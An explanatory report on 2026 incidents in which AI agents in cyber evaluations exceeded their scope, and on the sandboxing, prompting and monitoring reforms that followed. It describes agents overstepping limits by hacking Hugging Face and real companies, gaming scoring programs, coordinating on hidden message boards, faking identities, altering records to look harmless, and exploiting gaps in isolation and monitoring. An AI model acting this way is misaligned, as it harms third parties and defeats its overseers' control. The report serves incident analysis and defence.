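The first message came from a training run on May 12, when an agent couldn't reach a file it needed. It left a note in the package service asking for the file, in case another agent had it. Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own. The internal research model was in training while this board existed, and OpenAI found that some of the training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where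 the original was stored, copied it, and received a positive reward.

In reviews of one training run that contributed to the model, OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This may explain why the behaviour returned so quickly after OpenAI rebuilt the package service in early July, which erased the board. On July 8, agents running on the internal model found another way to leave messages.

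The new board grew quickly. Three hours after the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board.

A test of isolated agents can badly underestimate what the same agents would do with a shared notebook. Suppose an attack needs three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 10 per cent chance of making any one of them. A lone agent makes all three with probability 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. If 20 agents work independently, the chance that at least one of them makes all three is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2 per cent. If they share what they find, only one of them needs to make each discovery, and the chance that the group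 makes all three is (1 − 0.9^20)³, or about 68 per cent. This invented example assumes that agents can make the discoveries in any order and that each one is useful to everyone.

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face when one of them confirmed a first way into the company's systems. Participation then rose quickly to over 90 per cent.

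The agents also in effect pooled their budgets, so the budget for a single run no longer limited how much work could go into a task. The agent that started the main board had concluded its task was impossible. About ten hours later, it came across another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and passed on its notes. The second agent then coordinated hundreds of others and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods.

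Some agents that had little budget left, or believed their own task was already lost, also volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs, so that others could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even in a very long run.

They are less sure how much the cooperation helped overall. The agents never found the general method they were looking for to satisfy the scoring program, and their coordination often failed. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another complained that somebody had overwritten its work even though it had asked them to wait.

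### Unsolvable tasks and large budgets

OpenAI checked which tasks had led agents to use the board. The 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Many of these tasks may have no legitimate solution. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate from the ExploitGym team that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that no model had solved. One possible explanation for the gap is that OpenAI's scoring program checked only the hidden text, not how the agent obtained it, so a model could get credit without using the specified flaw.

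If only the hidden text earns a score, an agent gains nothing by correctly reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes such tasks as lacking a "safe exit" and notes that the company's agents rarely gave up. Persistence is useful on a hard task that has a solution, but on a task without one, further effort can only go into approaches that the evaluators didn't intend.

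Larger budgets gave the agents more time to try those approaches. OpenAI found that an agent's chance of taking part in the message board and the attack could rise with the difficulty of its task and the amount of reasoning it used. This may partly be because agents in longer runs have more chances to come across the board, but OpenAI also saw agents turn to riskier methods as their runs went on. Agents tend to reason longer about harder tasks, which makes the effects of difficulty and reasoning hard to separate, so the finding doesn't show how much a smaller budget alone would have reduced participation.

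The agents also kept going because they misunderstood the scoring. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that within about four hours, they had developed a general shortcut for producing the hidden text. They could have submitted the text for full marks. But they had read the public ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check. Some agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had obtained the hidden text, although this did not raise their scores.

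If the agents had known how OpenAI scored them, they might have stopped much earlier. ExploitGym would then have recorded a high score for cyber skill, even though the agents had earned that score mostly through a shortcut, and the attack that revealed the problem might not have happened.

### Warnings before July 19

OpenAI's staff and monitoring systems noticed parts of this behaviour almost two months before the company stopped the runs.

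| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July 5 incident remained unaware of how significant this was |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
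| July 5 | After heavy agent activity had crashed the package service, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared login, blocked the known flaws and rebuilt the service |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the package service | OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |

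Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, two days after the third of these warnings. OpenAI says it resumed them because its repairs were in place and the leaders responsible for the response didn't yet understand what the message board meant. They had treated the incident as a fault in one service. Responders had already linked the board to ExploitGym on June 27, but that information hadn't reached the leaders.

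The repairs made the package service safer but left the other causes in place. The benchmark still contained tasks that no model had solved, some agents still had very large budgets, and the production safeguards were still off. The internal model had also been trained while an unintended message board was available. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again.

The alert on July 19 came six days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face, which had disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It connected the break-in to its agents on July 20, after comparing evidence with Hugging Face.

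OpenAI's own systems suffered further damage on July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. Most of this happened after the alert but before responders started shutting down the runs.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That system didn't cover the July evaluations. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing how this incident had unfolded, so detecting it is an easier test than detecting an unfamiliar problem.

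### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Willison (2026) wrote on July 22 that the model had broken out to steal the test's answers, and Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. In its August report, OpenAI still described the agents' behaviour mainly as an attempt to find solutions online, a form of reward hacking.

Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60 joined mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, so that they could get it to accept a shortcut, and about 30 joined mainly to find solutions or records of other agents' runs. Many agents were already convinced that their task had no solution, so they had little reason to look for one.

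The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. OpenAI also describes agents that continued the attack because they were thinking about how to pass the scoring program. Most agents in the sample expressed both interests at some point, with 97 wanting information about the scoring or access to it and 89 wanting solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since a record of an earlier run might contain both a solution and clues about the scoring. They also had no time to check the classifications carefully.

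The difference still matters for test design. If agents mainly want answers, evaluators can reduce the temptation by storing the answers where agents can't reach them. This won't help much if agents want to understand the scoring, because uncertainty about the scoring is then part of their motive. Explaining the scoring rules might remove that motive, but here it would also have told the agents that their shortcut worked.

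The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read contain clear evidence that agents often recognised that hacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This weakens Fortune's early suggestion that the agents didn't know they were hacking Hugging Face, which it reported alongside a quote from one of the company's employees that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents declined to take part or refused particular steps, such as emailing the owner of a private dataset. But ethical objections rarely changed what agents did, and in the few cases where an agent considered alerting a person, it didn't.

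The three investigators who carried out the outside review spent six days at OpenAI and studied mainly July 7 to July 13. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, the full extent of the break-in and how well OpenAI responded. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's technical report before publication, so their work doesn't confirm the report's account of the missed warnings or the training runs.

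OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They acknowledge that they considered how their report might affect other companies' willingness to invite outside reviewers. They couldn't run the internal model themselves because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

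The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, although agents had altered parts of some of them. This was too much text to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to search and summarise it. They caught the model making mistakes and interpreting other agents' conduct too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Their counts of messages are more reliable than their findings about motives, which depend on the model's interpretation.

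### The same benchmark in a production harness

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often agents try to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic system prompts it uses in research with the harness and system prompt from Codex, its programming product. A system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before its task, and the Codex prompt includes instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. With the Codex harness and prompt, the rate of these attempts could fall to less than 1 per cent of the baseline.

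This is OpenAI's own result, and the company calls it preliminary. It gives no absolute rates and doesn't state how many runs it made or which models it used. It is also inconsistent about the product. In the summary post and another passage of the technical report, it attributes a more than hundredfold reduction to the ChatGPT harness. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

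If the result holds up, the models' behaviour in July depended heavily on how OpenAI ran them. METR had similarly suspected, in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, that prompts and instructions affect how often a model cheats. The result would also mean that evaluators may have removed more protection than they needed to. A test of cyber skill has to run without filters that block cyber work, but an instruction to leave other people's systems alone needn't interfere with attacking a practice program. OpenAI didn't report whether the production setup also lowered the ExploitGym score, so it is unknown how keeping such an instruction would affect the score.

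A better prompt changes what agents tend to do but doesn't narrow their permitted scope. Suppose 10 per cent of runs using the research prompt try to compromise outside infrastructure, and the production setup cuts this to 0.1 per cent. Among 20,000 runs, about 20 would still try. If one succeeds and the runs share a package service, it can pass its method to the others.

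## Tests with an open path to the internet (January to September 2026)

The ExploitGym agents had to exploit flaws in a package service before they could attack Hugging Face. In several other tests, agents reached real people and organisations without breaking through any isolation, because their environment already had an internet connection. The connection was open by mistake in environments built by Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, while UK AISI had opened one on purpose.

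### A false statement in the prompt

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic identified six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six attacked the same company, so there were three victims. Anthropic could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

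All six runs were capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also didn't list which systems were in scope.

A false statement like this does more harm than saying nothing, because an agent that trusts the prompt will conclude that any website it reaches is part of the exercise. The agent may not be able to tell from a website's appearance that it is real, since builders of security exercises often make their fictional companies look realistic.

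Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, but it missed some of them. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff found the missing transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, covers all four incidents, which took place in seven runs.

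| Model | What went wrong with the task | What the model did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its target unreachable, and a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it from giving up | Broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information | Almost always treated the machine as part of the exercise |
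| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Broke into the company's systems and copied user data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic is unsure whether the model's approach was the intended solution | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used one company's leaked credentials | Argued that the internet was simulated and continued |
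| Internal research model | The environment shut down the target after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Decided that the internet was a replica, but stopped when it recognised a real company |

Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found the real company. Mythos 5 reached the internet after 30 actions but published its package only after about 1,400. A limit of 1,000 actions would have ended both runs before these attacks, although it would also have cut short legitimate work on hard tasks. The limit wouldn't have prevented the internal model's attack, which began at around action 770.

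### How the models responded to signs that the targets were real

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to a failure of harness and operations than of alignment, meaning that the model's own conduct was not the main problem. It noted that the newest of the three models it had then identified, the internal one, had stopped without prompting. In September, Anthropic partly withdrew this reading, conceding that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

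The company's researchers had meanwhile tested the question by resampling. They cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. If the model attacks because of the false prompt, it should stop when it sees evidence that the target is real.

Early in the incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year 2026. During the run, the model recognised about 1 per cent of the results as real. When researchers showed each result by itself to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79 per cent of them likely to come from real systems.

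The researchers then added signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of continuations, up from about 11 per cent, yet it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. Only an outright statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped all attempts to publish the package by the original route. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 per cent of continuations.

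Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover them.

Opus 4.7 acted against the company in 69 per cent of unedited continuations, and in 67 per cent when researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model read material without changing anything. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced the rate to zero.

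The internal model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, was unusual. When researchers replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped in 5.5 per cent of continuations. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. The chance could be much lower if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

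Still, the internal model responded to evidence. It never stopped when researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when they wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real. When its instructions let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times during its incident, but the harness prevented it.

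The false prompt explains the internal model's attack fairly well, because the model usually stopped or looked elsewhere once it accepted that a target was real. It explains Mythos 5's behaviour less well, because that behaviour barely changed when the model's stated beliefs did. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real, so the lack of a stated scope mattered more in its case than the false statement about the internet.

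One weakness of these experiments is that the model continues from a transcript that may already contain its own harmful actions. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of continuations when it came immediately before the model's next turn, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. In July, the company thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The experiment doesn't test that directly, because an instruction at the start would reach a model that hadn't yet begun an attack. But the instruction would have to keep working for more than a thousand actions.

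### Other companies' models in Irregular's environments

Another Irregular customer, OpenAI (2026), reported on August 4 that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test. Here too, the prompt contained a false statement that there was no internet access, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The model found credentials for the site and used them to operate it.

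Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a flaw in a real outside service after a misconfiguration at Irregular gave it internet access, according to the newsletter LobsterBlog. Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on one scenario: a model helps a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers had checked the name they invented for the company but missed a little-known real domain. Models from several customers then attacked that domain. Opus 4.7 found accounts in the real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there.

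Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations, often with thousands of simulations. It also points out that a name that was safe when engineers chose it can become unsafe, because people keep registering new domains.

The shared cause of the incidents was the open internet connection. The clash of names doesn't explain all of them, since each of Anthropic's four incidents involved a different scenario and only Opus 4.7 attacked a company because of its name. The agents used a connection that was already there, although some coverage, including Johnson's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (2026), described these cases as sandbox escapes.

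Irregular argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model, because the website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. This is a fair point about skill, but it doesn't answer Anthropic's concern that a model with that skill didn't stop when it had reason to think its target was real.

### AISI's deliberate internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which seven models made 122 attempts in total. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and ran the models without the developers' cyber filters.

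Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 out-of-scope actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code and, when someone challenged it in public, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases came close to causing it and that people's vigilance, rather than technical barriers, prevented it.

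One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. These agents pooled their work on a public website, while the ExploitGym agents had used OpenAI's internal package service.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic on July 28. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days, because AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the evaluation as it ran.

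AISI also intended a narrower scope here than it permitted. OpenAI, which had a model in the test, reports that the prompt listed the simulated networks agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. The prompt didn't specify what agents could use the internet for. AISI meant them to use it for downloading tools, but the connection also let them open accounts, publish files and write to strangers. AISI also didn't tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. It hadn't been clear that earlier models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

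AISI had considered the risk of internet access for earlier generations of models and accepted it. It admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This failure differed from the one at Irregular because nobody at AISI was mistaken about the network, and a configuration check would have found the connection working as planned. AISI reports that it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to restrict access but had not reconsidered whether this test needed the same restrictions.

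### Why the rates can't be compared

AISI's post gives the number of runs for two of the seven models, which leaves 44 runs for the other five. Mythos 5's 17 actions all occurred in nine runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share of runs | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
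| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent intervals would be about 11 to 35 per cent for Mythos 5 and 1 to 15 per cent for Sol. If both models had the same underlying rate, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

But the runs weren't independent. AISI attributes the actions mainly to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Sol's run and some of the nine Mythos 5 runs might have stayed within scope if the first agent had never posted anything. The figures suggest that Mythos 5 was more likely to exceed its scope in this test, but not how much more likely.

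Anthropic's July figure, six runs in 141,006, is about one in 23,500. AISI's rate for Mythos 5 is thousands of times higher, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they count different things. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained access to a real organisation's systems. AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet, including failed attempts. The attack on the software project, the most serious case at AISI, would not have counted under Anthropic's definition because the maintainer rejected the code.

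The runs also differ. AISI gave every agent internet access and a hard task on one of two ranges. Anthropic's total covers several models and many kinds of cyber evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these combined an open connection with a task that gave the model a reason to look beyond its target.

The attack rate depends heavily on that missing number. If 600 of the 141,006 runs met both conditions, six attacks would mean that models attacked a real organisation in 1 per cent of the runs where they realistically could. If only 30 runs did, the rate would be 20 per cent, similar to the rate for Mythos 5 at AISI. Irregular's statement that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations has the same limitation, because it covers a whole programme of tests rather than only those where a path was open.

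### Setup, model or both

Anthropic first emphasised the setup and now blames both the setup and the model, although it still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if Irregular's environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI also attributes what happened in the ExploitGym runs partly to the model, since some of its training had rewarded similar behaviour. AISI found that a mistake in the prompt led some agents to believe that no solution existed within scope, and it thinks nearly impossible tasks encourage agents to go out of scope. But in other runs, agents had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended and still went out of scope.

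Some commentators have kept to the simpler explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* centres on the false statement and says the model believed it. The September assessment gives reasons to doubt that Mythos 5 did.

The harm in each incident required both an open path and a model that would take it, so dividing the blame into percentages makes little sense. Evaluators can instead measure how much the outcome changes when they vary only the model or only the setup.

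Several experiments have compared different models. Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, and measured how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and the older Opus 4.6 in 21 per cent. The differences don't follow the models' age or ability in any simple way. The rates are probably too high in absolute terms, because the program that ran the test was designed to provoke misbehaviour.

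A later Anthropic test called Siren used routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 per cent. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, the rate was between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent. The setup alone can't explain differences this large.

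Anthropic has also identified a possible cause in training, though it still hasn't found a single root cause. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The company released the other version, which its employees found much more usable, and now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers continued training a half-trained version of the model with more tasks of this kind. It scored an average of 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 (lower is better).

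Experiments that keep the model fixed show the effect of the setup just as clearly. The operator's note stopped Opus 4.7 completely, and permission to give up stopped the internal model once its target was gone. In the Siren test, stating the rules of the environment reduced attempts to go beyond it. OpenAI's comparison of research and production prompts on ExploitGym also suggests that the setup matters.

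These experiments can't show whether a model would do the same to a target it believed was real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that nothing around them was real, which was correct because the tests were simulated. The results therefore can't distinguish a model that attacks only simulated targets from one that convinces itself that any target is simulated.

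Anthropic's researchers also looked for unspoken doubts, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated for 234 actions. In 19 per cent of these, the tool produced signs that the model represented the environment as real. The researchers don't treat this as decisive because the tool can produce false explanations.

AISI could check its existing records for how often Mythos 5 left its scope with a correct prompt and with a faulty one. If the rates were similar, the faulty prompt was not the main cause. AISI's post doesn't give these rates, and agents' use of one another's accounts would make the comparison less reliable. A cleaner experiment would run several models separately on a copy of the range, varying whether they are told the truth about the internet and whether the task can be solved. This would show how much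 each factor matters and whether some models handle a misleading setup better than others.

Most of the evidence about Claude comes from Anthropic, which was more critical of its models in its September assessment than in its July report. Outside checks have been slow. By September 9, METR had agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. In August, AISI was still working out the scope of METR's review of AISI's own case.

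Neither review seems to have appeared by late November, although METR published other work on Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the risk report. A METR report of November 5 was about the speed of Anthropic's research and, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes, was separate from the investigation of the incidents. METR (2026) also scanned its own evaluations and by August 31 had found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party.

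## Limiting what a setup permits (from August 2026)

Before July 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on one layer of defence in its cyber tests, the configuration of the environment. If someone left a connection open by mistake, nothing else kept the agent off the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on August 31, 2026, concludes that the company needed several layers, including clear boundaries in the prompt, checks that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene during a run.

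Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand. But in Irregular's environments, the false statement in the prompt and the lack of a connection check both followed from the belief that there was no internet access. A program that tries to open a connection from inside the sandbox tests for access regardless of what anyone believes about the network.

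### The network and the paths around it

Anthropic now asks its partners to run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should lead to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. AISI will also now grant internet access only when someone has justified it.

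A default applies whenever nobody reconsiders a setup, so if the network had been closed by default, it would have stayed closed when AISI failed to revisit its decision in July. Having to justify access also makes evaluators identify what the task needs. If agents need the network only to download tools, evaluators can often copy the tools they are likely to need into the environment beforehand.

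AISI's sandboxing toolkit classifies isolation by tooling, host and network, and its guidelines recommend tailoring the sandbox to the evaluation. For example, an agent that only searches a fixed set of documents may not need a shell, so evaluators can restrict its tools. An agent that looks for new software flaws has to run code, and it would need the same skill to break out, so it needs strong isolation from the host machine. In AISI's July test, the agents reached outsiders through the network, which AISI had opened, and none tried to break out of its virtual machine.

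To find indirect paths, an evaluator can list every service a container can contact, then everything those services can contact, and continue until the list stops growing. In OpenAI's setup for ExploitGym, the internet would have appeared on the list at the second step, because the package service had its own internet connection.

In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend a strict allow-list of network destinations, a monitored gateway for any traffic the task requires, and single-use infrastructure where possible.

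Single-use infrastructure also separates one run from the next, because any notes an agent leaves on a machine are deleted with it. Simultaneous runs each need their own login and their own copy of any service they can write to. Neither measure would have kept AISI's agents apart, since they left their notes on a public website.

### Testing access from inside

Evaluators can find out what a sandbox actually permits by testing it from inside, since a configuration file shows only what they meant to close. The simplest test is a script that uses the agent's own account to try to contact outside addresses, write to shared services and reach the machines of other runs. This would probably have found the open connection in Irregular's environments within seconds, but it wouldn't have found the path that the ExploitGym agents used, because that depended on flaws nobody at OpenAI knew about.

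Anthropic therefore also asks partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the setup. The model first studies the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and the test runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

Two of AISI's own exercises suggest that such searches can be productive. In one, its staff spent two weeks using models to look for errors in a staging copy of its research platform. AISI reports that they found several real problems, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. In the other, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on the platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

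A test that finds nothing is reassuring only if it was long enough. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw in each run, it has only a 2 per cent chance of finding it in 20 trial runs, but over a 99 per cent chance in 5,000 evaluation runs. Anthropic recommends lengthy testing for this reason. Finding nothing is also reassuring only about the model tested, since a stronger one may find flaws it missed.

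Even after these reforms, an evaluator could overlook a way into protected systems. In December, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had built without a planned attack route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a router fault let agents disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. The agents therefore started with more access than AISI intended, though nobody outside was at risk because AISI had disabled internet access.

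### Truthful prompts, solvable tasks and budgets

Anthropic wants every prompt to list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It also recommends phrasing the limits as instructions. If someone misconfigures the network, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" still applies.

Before a run, partners should also confirm that each task has a solution. AISI is adding checks that agents can solve its tasks by the intended route. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) reports that when AISI compared an old cyber range with a harder new one, some runs on the new range received the old range's instructions, which made the task seem unsolvable. The checks need to catch this error, but a script that solves the task automatically would miss it because it doesn't read the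 prompt. A person has to compare the instructions with the solution.

Such errors may be common. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments in the spring, it flagged over 10 per cent of them for problems that included broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities for reward hacking. At that rate, a set of 40 challenges would contain about four faulty ones. Automatic checks aren't enough, because Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

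When an agent is tested on finding unknown flaws, nobody can confirm in advance that every task has a solution. The agent then needs permission to give up without a penalty, which worked with Anthropic's internal model.

A budget can limit exposure as well as cost. Evaluators can cap the number of steps in each run and across all runs, and end a run automatically when its target stops responding. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues a test where results are uncertain and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough. AISI built it to save computation, but skipping unnecessary runs also leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong. Anthropic's practices for partners include no limit on budgets. OpenAI promised in August to review the conditions for stopping outside tests.

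### Monitoring a run and halting an evaluation

Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the runs had ended. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to the company that an April incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incident. The January incident took even longer to discover.

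For its internal cyber tests, Anthropic has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the harness carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners should similarly monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor needs a description of the intended scope to distinguish an attack on the practice target from an attack on somebody else.

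The US agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys such as a fake password. No legitimate step in the task requires a canary, so an agent that uses one has probably left its scope.

Stopping one run may not be enough if hundreds of others have the same access. Evaluators need a way to close the network and stop every run at once, and the person on call needs the authority to use it. At OpenAI in June, on-call staff knew about the message board and advised against stopping. The agencies recommend planning to shut agents down if a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, so that they don't run unmonitored. Before a restart, operators should check that the monitors, logs, allow-lists and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk.

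### What evaluators had done and what they had promised

The announcements in August mixed finished work with plans.

| Organisation | In place at the time | Promised or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (August 31) | Blocking classifier for internal cyber tests; stronger isolation for high-risk internal sandboxes; outside tests resumed under the new practices | Repairs to other sandbox misconfigurations; practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards |
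| AISI (August 4) | All affected runs stopped; fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations | The same controls in cyber ranges; live monitoring; more checks on tasks; an audit of past evaluations |
| OpenAI, on tests by outside partners (August 4) | Irregular had added safeguards to the affected environment | A review of isolation, credentials, monitoring, internet access and stopping conditions; clearer rules for reporting incidents |

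Some of the promised changes were in place by the end of the year. AISI published an update on its security changes on October 1, which also listed remaining work. It ran all the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular has described further work on documenting and revalidating its environments.

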